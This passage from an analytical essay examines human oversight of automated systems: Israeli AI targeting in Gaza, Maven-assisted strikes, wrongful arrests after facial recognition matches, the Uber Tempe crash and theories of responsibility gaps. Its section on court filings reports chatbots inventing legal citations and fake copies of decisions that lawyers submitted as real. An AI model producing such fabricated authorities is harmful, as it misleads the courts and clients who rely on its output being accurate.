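Reports about Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used in Gaza, describe a different kind of mistake. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and officers described checking little more than whether the person was a man. According to Abraham, the army had approved Lavender for wide use after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding that it was right about 90% of the time.

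At that error rate, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people, although the army did not attack everyone on the list. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. Checking that the target was male might have revealed that a woman was using a suspect's phone, but not that Lavender had marked the wrong man.

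The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Abraham's sources said Lavender also scored how closely people resembled known militants. If so, it did part of the work of identifying targets for the analysts.

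Later reporting gave more support to the claim that the search for targets was hurried than to the exact time reportedly spent on each one. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that Israel had used up much of its pre-war list of vetted targets within days and had then adopted an unproven method that relied heavily on AI to find new ones. The newspaper also reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had allowed officers to endanger up to 20 civilians in a strike. Kahn and colleagues, who ran the West Point study, doubt reports that reviews lasted only seconds. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a review, since an officer could approve a name in 20 seconds while others still had to locate the person and plan the strike.

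Even if the figure is right, it does not prove automation bias. The officers in Abraham's report did not think Lavender was infallible, and one said he had added nothing beyond a stamp of approval. If commanders knew and accepted that about one name in ten was wrong, officers who approved names quickly were carrying out a policy. The objection would then be to that policy, and teaching officers about automation bias would not have addressed it.

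At Minab, by contrast, the reported error began in a human record, and a machine passed it on. If Lavender had produced a wrong name, the error would have started in the software, and an officer who approved the name would have made a commission error. An army that uses both kinds of system therefore needs separate checks on how old its records are and how often its software misidentifies people.

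### Somalia before and after Maven

Single cases cannot show whether AI makes war more or less dangerous for civilians overall. In November 2026 Airwars published Shabibi's analysis of American strikes in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven's software in December 2017. The headline was about increased civilian harm, but the text below it made the more cautious claim that there was no evidence the AI had reduced harm.

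The cautious claim is easier to defend because the military has not disclosed which strikes Maven assisted, so Shabibi could not compare them directly with the others. Comparing strikes before and after Maven's arrival would include later strikes that it did not assist. If Maven had assisted a quarter of the later strikes and made those 20% less harmful, the average harm per strike would have fallen by only 5%, which could easily go unnoticed in a small number of strikes.

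In March 2017, nine months before the software arrived, President Trump also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, which could have raised civilian deaths on its own. Colin Carroll, who led the work of integrating Maven, told the journalist Katrina Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars of the time, so results from there may not apply elsewhere. Reporting on deaths in remote areas is also uneven, so an apparent increase could partly reflect better reporting.

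It also matters whether researchers count deaths per strike or total deaths. Suppose an air force carries out 40 strikes a year and kills an average of 0.5 civilians per strike, or 20 in total. If AI lowers the average to 0.4 but allows 60 strikes, the total rises to 24. A general could then truthfully say that the technology had made strikes safer, even though more civilians had died.

### When every strike is lawful

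Shereshevsky and the international lawyer Yuval Shany argue that producing targets faster can weaken restraint in this way even if every strike is lawful. The law of war judges the proportionality of each attack separately and sets no fixed limit on the total harm from attacks that each pass the test. So even if no one breaks or changes a rule, AI can remove the restraint that came from a shortage of targets.

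Some evidence suggests that armies use the extra capacity. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that an AI system had produced 100 targets in Gaza in a single day, compared with about 50 a year before, and that the army had attacked half of them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in the Iran war, the United States had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, and Israel had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets. According to five people familiar with the issue, both militaries were using Maven. These figures do not show how many targets the two countries would have attacked without AI, since a government that wants an overwhelming first attack can also hire more planners.

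The pace also multiplies mistakes. If only one entry in 500 on a target list were wrong, an army that attacked 5,500 targets would hit 11 sites by mistake. If it attacked 1,000 of those targets on the first day, it would hit two of those sites before it could learn from the first error and correct the list.

A longer list could help civilians if commanders used it to choose the least harmful way of achieving the same result. An army with five possible ways to disable a radar network could avoid the one beside a hospital. A rapid campaign might also end a war sooner. The legal test allows less civilian harm for less valuable targets, so an army that has already hit the most important sites should accept less harm when striking the rest. But this limit protects civilians only if officers estimate the value of each target honestly, and they may find it hard to call a target unimportant when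 a machine has just recommended it.

An army could also limit the number of targets it attacks each day to what its staff can properly check. Suppose each check takes 30 minutes and includes looking at a recent image and searching for public information about the site. Checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, which 63 people could do in one eight-hour shift. With fewer people, the commander would have to attack fewer targets or start the checks earlier.

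## Arrests made on mistaken facial recognition matches

A wrongful arrest can lead to a lawsuit, unlike a mistaken military strike, which an army can keep secret. Lawsuits in the United States have shown in some detail how a mistaken facial recognition match leads to an arrest.

Facial recognition software converts a face into a set of numbers and looks for stored photographs with similar numbers. Police give it a picture of a suspect, called a probe image, and it returns a list of possible matches. Many police forces have a rule that a match is only an investigative lead, so officers may use it to decide whom to investigate but need other evidence before arresting anyone.

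### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018, a man stole watches from a Shinola store in Detroit while a security camera recorded him. Kashmir Hill described what followed in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020), an article in The New York Times. Michigan's state police ran a facial recognition search with a blurry still from the video, and the software returned the driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams, who lived in a Detroit suburb. The search report carried a warning that it was not a positive identification and did not provide probable cause, the grounds American police need for an arrest.

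Detroit police then put Williams's photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor who worked for the store. She had seen the theft only on video. She picked Williams, and in January 2020 officers arrested him outside his home in front of his wife and daughters. They held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

The police had a match and an identification, which seemed to satisfy the rule, but the two were not independent because both came from the same video. The contractor could only confirm that Williams looked like the man in the picture, which was why the software had selected him.

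### Why the second check adds so little

Suppose police search 10 million photographs with software that wrongly matches an image of the culprit to one in every million photographs of other people. The search will return about ten innocent people whether or not the culprit is in the database, and the list alone does not show which is the case.

If the culprit is there and the software finds him too, the list has 11 names. Someone picked from it at random has a 9% chance of being the culprit. The table uses Bayes' rule and made-up probabilities to show how further evidence would change that figure.

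| Evidence about the person | Chance of it if he is the culprit | Chance of it if he is innocent | Resulting chance that he is the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The match alone | – | – | 9% |
| A witness picks him, ignoring the resemblance | 80% | 10% | 44% |
| A witness picks him, allowing for the resemblance | 80% | 60% | 12% |
| Phone records place him near the crime | 100% | 1% | 91% |

A line-up is useful when police suspect someone for reasons unrelated to his face, because a witness is then unlikely to pick an innocent suspect. After a facial recognition search, an innocent suspect usually resembles the culprit more than the other people in the line-up do, so a witness who honestly picks the most similar face will often pick the suspect. Phone records are a much better check because looking like the culprit does not make someone more likely to have been near the crime.

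Police normally investigate the closest match, and if the picture is clear and the culprit is in the database, he will usually rank high. But if he is not in the database, the closest match is an innocent person who looks very much like him. A larger database is more likely to include the culprit, but it also includes more people who resemble him. With 100,000 photographs, the software in the example would return an innocent person in only about one search in ten.

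Police in Florida arrested Robert Dillon after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a man who had tried to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach in November 2023. According to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026), an officer used his phone to photograph the security footage on a screen, and police searched with those pictures. Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* reports that the system held tens of millions of photographs at its peak and included Dillon in its list of possible matches. A police report described the match as 93% certain. If that was a similarity score, which such software normally produces, it measured how alike the faces were, not the chance that Dillon was the culprit.

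A restaurant employee then picked Dillon out of a line-up, according to *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), an announcement by the American Civil Liberties Union, the civil-rights organisation that represents him. The police also had evidence suggesting that he was not the suspect. An employee had called the suspect a regular customer, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away, and a search of licence-plate cameras had not found his car in the area. His lawsuit alleges that the police left this evidence out of their application for the arrest warrant. Prosecutors dropped the charges after his lawyer showed that he had been at work that day.

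### Examiners who check a match

Officers or specialist examiners often compare the two photographs themselves, which is difficult even for people who do it every day. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), David White and colleagues asked people to find a target face in lists of similar faces from a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants made errors in more than half of the searches for adults. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students, but specially trained facial examiners did better than both groups by 20 percentage points.

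The software's answer can also influence the person checking it. In *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition* (2020), John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin asked more than 300 volunteers to rate how likely two photographs were to show the same person. Some volunteers first read a label stating that a computer or another person had judged the faces to be the same or different. Seeing the label moved their ratings by a full step on the scale, whether the judgment was attributed to a computer or a person.

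The volunteers told matching pairs from non-matching ones equally well with and without the label, but the label changed how much similarity they required before they called a pair a match. An examiner who reacted in the same way would accept more of the software's correct matches and also more of its mistakes. Trained examiners may be less easily influenced than these volunteers.

Adding reviewers helps little if the same resemblance misleads them all. This limits what the EU AI Act can achieve by requiring two people to verify a match.

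After the Williams case, Detroit introduced a policy requiring three sign-offs, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). In February 2023, Detroit police still arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a false match and a line-up.

### Known wrongful arrests

In the spring of 2026, the ACLU named 14 people who had been wrongfully arrested after false facial recognition matches (Yu and Wessler, *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*), and by June it counted 15. At least seven of the arrests on its list followed a line-up tainted by a false match. The most recent count is from Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research and advocacy group, who knew of at least 16 in September 2026 (Attack of the Fanboy, *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*).

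The true number of mistaken arrests is probably higher. A 2024 Washington Post investigation, listed in the AI Incident Database, found that police had arrested hundreds of people after facial recognition linked them to a crime. Many of them never learned about the match, because police seldom disclose that they used facial recognition. Most of those arrests may have been justified, but a defendant who does not know about a match cannot challenge it.

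Most of the people known to have been wrongly arrested are Black, though Dillon is white. Tests have found higher false match rates for people of colour, women, and younger and older people. The best recent algorithms show only very small differences between groups, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. Smaller differences would not protect people when the search uses a poor image or officers do not check the result.

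### Ways around the lead-only rule

In 2025, police in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used false identity cards to steal from banks. Facial recognition software matched the photograph on a false card to a social-media picture of Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. According to Origo's *Hat hónapig volt börtönben egy nagymama egy MI-alapú arcfelismerő tévedése miatt* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the police thought the software had analysed the banks' camera footage, but it had analysed only the photograph on the card. Fargo's police chief at the time later pointed out that a person whose photograph is on a false card did not necessarily use it.

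US Marshals arrested Lipps in July 2025, and she stayed in jail until prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 December. Her bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee during the thefts. According to her lawsuit, police in neighbouring West Fargo had seen the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports that West Fargo's policy barred officers from relying on a match alone. A rule that treats a match only as a lead can therefore prevent mistaken charges when officers follow it.

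Better software would not prevent every such arrest, because police can arrest the wrong person even when the match is correct. In Jacksonville, Florida, someone posing as another man sent that man's photographs to an undercover officer during an operation against child abuse. WUSF's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) reports that facial recognition correctly identified the man in the photographs, and police arrested him without establishing that he had sent them.

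People can also drop the warning that a match is only a lead when they pass the information on. Yu and Wessler describe how a bank investigator sent an email list of police and private investigators a picture of the suspect in a series of frauds in Maryland. Someone on the list ran a search and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma. The investigator told police in one county that the identification came from facial recognition software. Police in two other counties heard only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first county's case. Williams spent six months in jail in 2021, and prosecutors eventually dropped all the charges.

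A Kentucky detective is accused of hiding a facial recognition match from the court. A man had tried to cash a false cheque in Florence in August 2024, and software linked his picture to a police photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio. Under Florence police policy, a match could not establish probable cause without further investigation. According to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an Argentine legal report, the detective told the court that he had found the photograph with "investigative tools" and that the two men matched. Police arrested Osorio in January 2025, although he had been at work in Nebraska on the day of the attempt.

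In November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith allowed Osorio's lawsuit to proceed. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). He compared unquestioning reliance on the software to relying on a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. At this stage the judge had to assume that Osorio's allegations were true, and the detective denies wrongdoing. If the allegations are true, the court that issued the warrant could not have applied the lead-only rule, because it did not know there had been a match.

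### What police gain from the software

Police argue that facial recognition gives them leads in cases where they have a picture of the culprit and little else. New York's police department reports that in 2019 it received 9,850 search requests and found 2,510 possible matches, including in 68 murders and 66 rapes. The figures don't measure how many of the matches were right, how many crimes they solved, or how many of those crimes detectives would have solved anyway.

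In *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2024), Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues compared cities that adopted the technology with others over time and found that adoption was associated with lower rates of homicide and other serious violence. Cities that buy facial recognition may also improve their policing in other ways, so this is suggestive evidence, not proof, that the software reduced violence.

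Facial recognition is safest when police already have independent evidence. In 2018 a man killed five people at a newspaper office in Annapolis, Maryland. Police caught him at the scene, and when he would not cooperate, they used facial recognition to identify him. A wrong match might have given them the wrong name, but it would not have led them to arrest the wrong person, because they already had the gunman in custody.

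### Detroit's new rules

In June 2024, Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000 (Insurance Journal, *Detroit to Pay $300K to Man Wrongfully Accused of Shoplifting*, 2024) and to change how its police use the software. The terms are in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024). The city did not admit liability.

Police may now run a search only for serious violent crimes and home invasions, which would have ruled out the search that led to Williams. Two examiners and a supervisor must approve a match. Before a line-up, a supervisor must make sure that reliable evidence other than the match links the suspect to the crime, and the witness must have seen the culprit in person. Even after a match and a line-up, an arrest requires further independent evidence and written approval from two commanders.

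These rules directly address the problem in the table, because they require police to look for evidence that does not depend on the suspect's face. Other changes to line-ups help less. The officer who shows the photographs must not know which one shows the suspect, which prevents hints, but an innocent lookalike still resembles the culprit just as closely. The line-up also must not include the photograph that the search returned, but another picture of the same person would have much the same effect.

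The rules do not define independent evidence, which is a weakness. They give examples such as phone data and DNA, either of which could clear an innocent suspect. But they also list eyewitness testimony, which might only repeat that the culprit looked like the suspect. A stricter rule would count evidence as independent only if it would probably have been different had police got the wrong person. The rules also do not expressly require officers to look for an alibi. An officer could collect a few facts that fit the suspect without checking where he was at the time, even though that check would have cleared the suspect in several of these cases.

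Officers may also ignore the rules, as the detective in Florence allegedly did. Detroit has made that harder. Police must attach a report to any warrant request, showing the probe image and anything about it that makes the match less reliable. An officer can be fired for a violation, and the federal court can enforce the settlement until June 2028. The department also had to audit its arrests and warrants from February 2017 to August 2023 that followed a match, and notify prosecutors of any that lacked independent evidence. The settlement does not require the department to publish the results.

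The ACLU's list includes three wrongful arrests in Detroit, all before the settlement. The lack of later Detroit cases on the list is encouraging but weak evidence, since such cases can take years to become public. Kimberlee Williams was arrested in 2021, but the ACLU added her to its list only in 2026.

The rules will prevent some arrests on correct matches, but only when police look for independent evidence and find none. Officers may still use a match to decide where to look, and if they find nothing else, they have little reason to think they have the right person.

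## Who is held responsible, from a fatal crash to false court citations

Detroit paid Robert Williams for his wrongful arrest without admitting liability. When people and software both contribute to a harm, the victim may get compensation without anyone accepting blame, or see someone blamed without getting a full explanation. After an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, prosecutors charged the employee in the driver's seat but not the company. Lawyers who submit citations that a chatbot invented also take most of the blame, and the chatbot's maker is usually not a party to the case. But the lawyers had far more time to prevent their error than the Uber employee had to prevent the crash.

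### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The system was driving, and Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to monitor it and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

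The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Whenever the classification changed, the system stopped using her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had also left crossing the road out of the goals it could assign to a pedestrian who was not at a crosswalk.

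The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the car to wait one second before braking, without alerting the operator. The car would then brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just make it less severe. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. Her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking towards the place where the NTSB said she had put it. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to react in time to prevent the crash.

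### Uber's decisions

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever the experimental system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash with its braking on and varied how Herzberg moved. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 simulations and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed its sensors worked perfectly. But a British research centre repeated the scenario on a test track, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

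About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it test more cars. The remaining operator had to watch the road and record unusual events on a tablet. A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. The few checks Uber did make had already caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban in less than a year. It retrained nine and dismissed nine.

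Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. The NTSB called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the same lapse in monitoring that Bainbridge described in 1983. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash and listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs. The NTSB investigates to prevent future accidents and does not assign legal blame.

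### One guilty plea

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had once taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). They therefore sent the case to another county's attorney, Sheila Polk. In her letter of 4 March 2019, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but did not explain why. With Uber cleared, she returned the case to Maricopa County, which charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020.

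In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers said she had been reading Uber's staff messages on her work phone while the television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat (Newsday, 2023, carrying the Associated Press report). If so, part of the distraction came from her job. Because she pleaded guilty, no trial tested this account against the NTSB's differing one.

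The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that a crash was inevitable once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee. Both claims can be true, because Vasquez neglected a duty she understood, and Uber made her attention the main safeguard even though it had evidence that operators' attention lapsed. Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash (Fortune, 2019), so it paid compensation without being found criminally liable.

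### What carries over to advice

Vasquez was supervising a machine rather than taking its advice. The car kept going unless she stopped it, whereas a decision-support system's recommendation has no effect until a person acts on it. The case therefore provides little evidence about how people weigh a recommendation against their own judgment.

The comparison is still useful because Vasquez, like many people who review machine advice, was the last person who could catch an error. Other people had decided what the machine would show her, how much warning she would get and which other safeguards to remove. The difference between supervision and advice also shrinks when an officer has so many targets to review that approval becomes the default and stopping a strike takes effort.

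### Lawyers and invented cases

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions. A chatbot can produce a convincing citation for a decision that does not exist, because legal citations follow a regular pattern. Courts and lawyers call such a citation a hallucination.

The best-known case is Mata v. Avianca, in which a passenger sued an airline for an injury. His lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six non-existent decisions. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the decisions, the passenger's lawyers submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. The legal scholar Damien Charlotin notes in his database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, that the judge punished them for standing by the false cases as well as for the original mistake.

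In June 2025 England's High Court considered two such cases together, in a judgment known as Ayinde. In one, a junior barrister had cited five non-existent cases on behalf of a homeless man seeking housing. In the other, a solicitor had relied on legal research his client had done using AI. The court referred the lawyers to their professional regulators. It thought there were grounds to start contempt proceedings against the barrister but decided not to, partly because of unanswered questions about the people who had trained and supervised her.

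Courts hold lawyers responsible for false citations because a lawyer who signs a document vouches for its contents. This is fairer than holding a driver responsible when a car's automation fails, because a lawyer has time to look up each case before the deadline. Checking whether a case exists usually takes a few minutes.

Courts sometimes penalize clients as well as lawyers for false citations. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark dispute in which the defendant's lawyer repeatedly filed false citations. He had put one brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, and 14 of the 60 cases it cited did not exist. The judge ended the dispute by ruling against his client and later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

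Accountability involves explaining one's conduct as well as facing consequences, but some lawyers are fined without giving an explanation. Reason's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) reports that a New York judge ordered the lawyer Tricia Lindsay to describe in detail how she had drafted two briefs that cited invented cases. She replied that she normally checks every citation by hand, but never said where the false ones had come from. The judge fined her $2,500.

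### Whether sanctions deter

The number of known cases has grown quickly since Mata, although the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalls thinking that the publicity around it would warn lawyers off similar mistakes. Charlotin's database held 129 cases in May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, and 1,455 a year later. By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to the software vendor Vaquill (2026). It had grown by about five cases a day since May 2026.

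This growth shows that sanctions have not stopped false citations, but they may still deter some. If lawyers and litigants used AI for ten times as many documents as before, and sanctions halved the share with false citations, the number of cases would still rise fivefold. Judges may also have become better at spotting false citations, and the database's count depends partly on volunteers' reports. Many of the people in the database represented themselves and had no professional licence to lose.

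A simple rule shows when a sanction would make a self-interested lawyer check. Let *q* be the chance that her document contains a false citation, *d* the chance that someone discovers it, *S* the cost of the sanction to her and *k* the cost of checking. Checking pays only if

*qdS* > *k*.

Suppose *q* is 10%, *d* is 50% and checking takes two hours of her time, worth $600. A $5,000 fine makes checking worth $250 to her, while a $60,000 fine makes it worth $3,000. But her decision depends on her estimate of *q*. If she thinks only one such document in 200 contains a false citation, checking is worth $150 to her even with the $60,000 fine.

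Lawyers who underestimate the risk need information more than higher fines. Even specialised legal research tools hallucinate 17% to 33% of the time, according to a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). These errors include false claims about real cases. At the lower rate, a lawyer who accepted ten answers without checking would have an 84% chance of accepting at least one error, if the errors were independent. Newer tools may do better.

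Some lawyers, however, have submitted false citations despite knowing the risk. In Illinois, a partner at a large law firm used ChatGPT to write part of a court submission that cited a non-existent case. She had already published a warning about using AI without checking its output, and another court had sanctioned her for the same fault, according to Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*. In Mississippi, a judge removed all four lawyers from a case after both sides cited invented decisions. Two months after one of them appeared before the judge to explain herself, another court sanctioned her for the same fault, according to Mondaq's *All Lawyers In Action Removed From The Record For Misuse Of AI*.

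Such repeat offenders show that a sanction does not reliably change even the behaviour of the person who receives it. Other lawyers may have started checking after reading about these cases, but we can't infer how many from the repeat offences. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka and colleagues, people checked more when they knew they would have to answer for their accuracy, but a busy lawyer may expect that nobody will check their work.

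Courts could change that expectation by using software to check whether the cases cited in every submission exist. This would raise *d* and catch many false citations before an opponent spent money answering them. It would not catch real cases that lawyers had misdescribed. To measure deterrence properly, researchers could check random samples of court documents filed before and after a court introduced heavier sanctions, and compare them with documents from courts that had not.

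### Matthias's responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article about machines that learn. He argued that the makers and operators of such a machine may be unable, even in principle, to predict what it will do, and so lack the knowledge and control that blame requires. Society would then have to either give up these machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

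Neither case here fits this description well. Uber could not have known that its system would misclassify Herzberg that night, but it employed operators because it expected the system to make mistakes. Those operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks. Similarly, a lawyer can know that a chatbot sometimes invents cases without being able to predict which ones. Someone who leaves a trench uncovered is responsible when a person falls in, even if he could not have predicted who.

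Matthias's argument is more convincing when nobody had reason to expect that kind of failure and nobody could have checked for it. An intelligence analyst might be in that position if an AI summary misled her and the records that would have exposed the problem belonged to a foreign service. Even then, the managers who gave her the tool might have been able to foresee the problem.

### Many hands and the nearest person

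In "Accountability in a Computerized Society" (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the problem of many hands. Many people usually contribute to a computer system, so when it causes harm, there may be no single person whose decision explains it. Her main example was the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. She argued that people can share the cost of compensation, but that one person's accountability does not shrink because others are accountable too.

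This fits Uber closely, because each decision depended on another safeguard that was weaker than it seemed. The engineers who delayed the braking counted on the operator to react. The managers who removed the second operator counted on a simpler tablet to make the work manageable for one person. Supervisors usually looked at the videos only after someone had reported a problem.

It also fits the Illinois law firm. The partner who used ChatGPT knew that other partners would review her work, but the lead lawyer did not consider checking the cases to be part of his final review. Suppose one careful reviewer catches 90% of false citations. Four equally capable reviewers who each check only 30% of the citations would each catch 27%. Together they would catch about 72%, fewer than the one careful reviewer, assuming they choose what to check independently. The court fined the firm $50,000 and the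 partner $10,000, which gave both a reason to check.

In a 2019 article, Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when many people are involved, the nearest human operator can take the blame for a system despite having had little control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Elish called such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

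Vasquez only partly fits the description of a crumple zone. She could have prevented the crash by watching the road, and she knew she was supposed to, so calling her a crumple zone should not mean that she was blameless. But she had no control over the braking delay, the missing colleague or the lack of supervision. The stronger complaint is that she alone faced prosecution, and that Polk gave the public no reasons for treating Uber differently. The lawyers fit less well, because they chose to use a chatbot and chose not to read the cases. A junior lawyer whose manager gave her AI drafts and no time to check them would be a better example.

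### Four kinds of gap

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that the term "responsibility gap" covers four separate problems. AI can make it harder to find someone who deserves blame (a gap in culpability), for people to explain their own conduct (moral accountability), for the public to get explanations from officials (public accountability), and for people to recognise and carry out their duty to prevent harm (active responsibility).

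| Gap | Tempe | False citations |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Vasquez admitted a crime, but no court examined Uber's conduct | The lawyer who signed is usually at fault |
| Moral accountability | Vasquez told investigators she was using the car's tablet, but its data contradicted her | Lindsay never said where her citations came from |
| Public accountability | The NTSB explained the crash, but Polk did not explain her decision | Judges publish their reasons |
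| Active responsibility | Uber's test division had no dedicated safety manager | Partners in Illinois left the checking to one another |

Separating the gaps helps because they need different remedies. The guilty plea settled Vasquez's culpability but did not explain why Uber was not charged. A fine publicly establishes who was at fault in a court case, but the next firm may still have no one whose job is to check citations. In both cases, finding someone to blame afterwards was easier than making sure beforehand that someone would prevent the harm.

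### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where campaigners wanted human control to involve more than pressing a button. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) turned it into two conditions. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and accept that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

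Uber's car failed the tracking condition. Its designers did not want it to hit pedestrians, but the software could not respond properly to someone crossing outside a crosswalk. It is less clear whether the car met the tracing condition. Engineers understood the braking delay, and Vasquez had received training on the system's limits. But the engineers were not in the car, and the NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately recognised how likely operators were to stop paying attention.

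A chatbot that invents cases also fails the tracking condition, because its text can look right whether or not the case exists. The lawyer's check should connect the text to the facts. If she skips it, the tracing condition may still hold, because she knows the court will blame her. Sanctions strengthen tracing, but they improve tracking only if they lead someone to check. The repeat offenders show that sanctions do not always have this effect.

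### The case against responsibility gaps

Some philosophers think the worry about responsibility gaps is mistaken. Daniel Tigard argued in "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap" (2021) that responsibility takes several forms, and that people are flexible in how they hold one another responsible. If it makes little sense to punish someone, others can still ask her for an explanation or expect her to put things right. People can also take responsibility for a mistake that was mostly someone else's. Keckley (2026), in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, describes a Delaware lawyer who received at the last minute a brief containing invented authorities, but took responsibility for its errors. The judge found that he and two colleagues had broken professional rules, but fined only the colleagues.

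Peter Königs (2022) challenged those who worry about responsibility gaps to say exactly when these occur and why they matter. One can put the challenge as a dilemma. If the people who built or used a machine took an unreasonable risk, they are to blame for that, even if they could not predict the particular harm. If they took every reasonable precaution, the harm was an accident, like a death from a rare reaction to a well-tested drug, and nobody ought to be blamed. Either way, there is no harm that someone ought to answer for but no one can.

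Sceptics can add that blame is often unnecessary. The law can make a company pay for damage without proof that anyone was at fault, as is often the case in product liability. Companies can also learn from accidents without a conviction. By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had restored the second operator, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed cameras that sounded an alert when an operator looked away for several seconds. But prosecutors had not yet cleared the company, so fear of punishment may have contributed to these changes.

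The dilemma is a strong argument about culpability in both cases. In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) says it is unresolved whether the clinician, the developer or the hospital should answer for a harmful diagnosis. A sceptic could reply that having three candidates does not leave a gap in responsibility, since more than one of them may be to blame.

However, the dilemma assumes that people can find out which risks someone took and whether those risks were reasonable. That takes records and explanations, which may be unavailable because of secrecy or badly designed software. The philosopher John Danaher also warned in 2016 that people may look for a scapegoat when they want to punish someone for a harm but no one deserves it. Even if Königs is right that nobody ought to be blamed for some accidents, the public may wrongly believe that someone must be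 guilty, and the person nearest the machine is an easy target.

### A target approved on an outdated file

Suppose an army destroys a school because its files still list the building as a military base, as reportedly happened at Minab. An inquiry could ask what each person involved knew, how much time they had and what they could have done. The table gives hypothetical answers.

| Person | Knowledge | Time | Power |
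|---|---|---|---|
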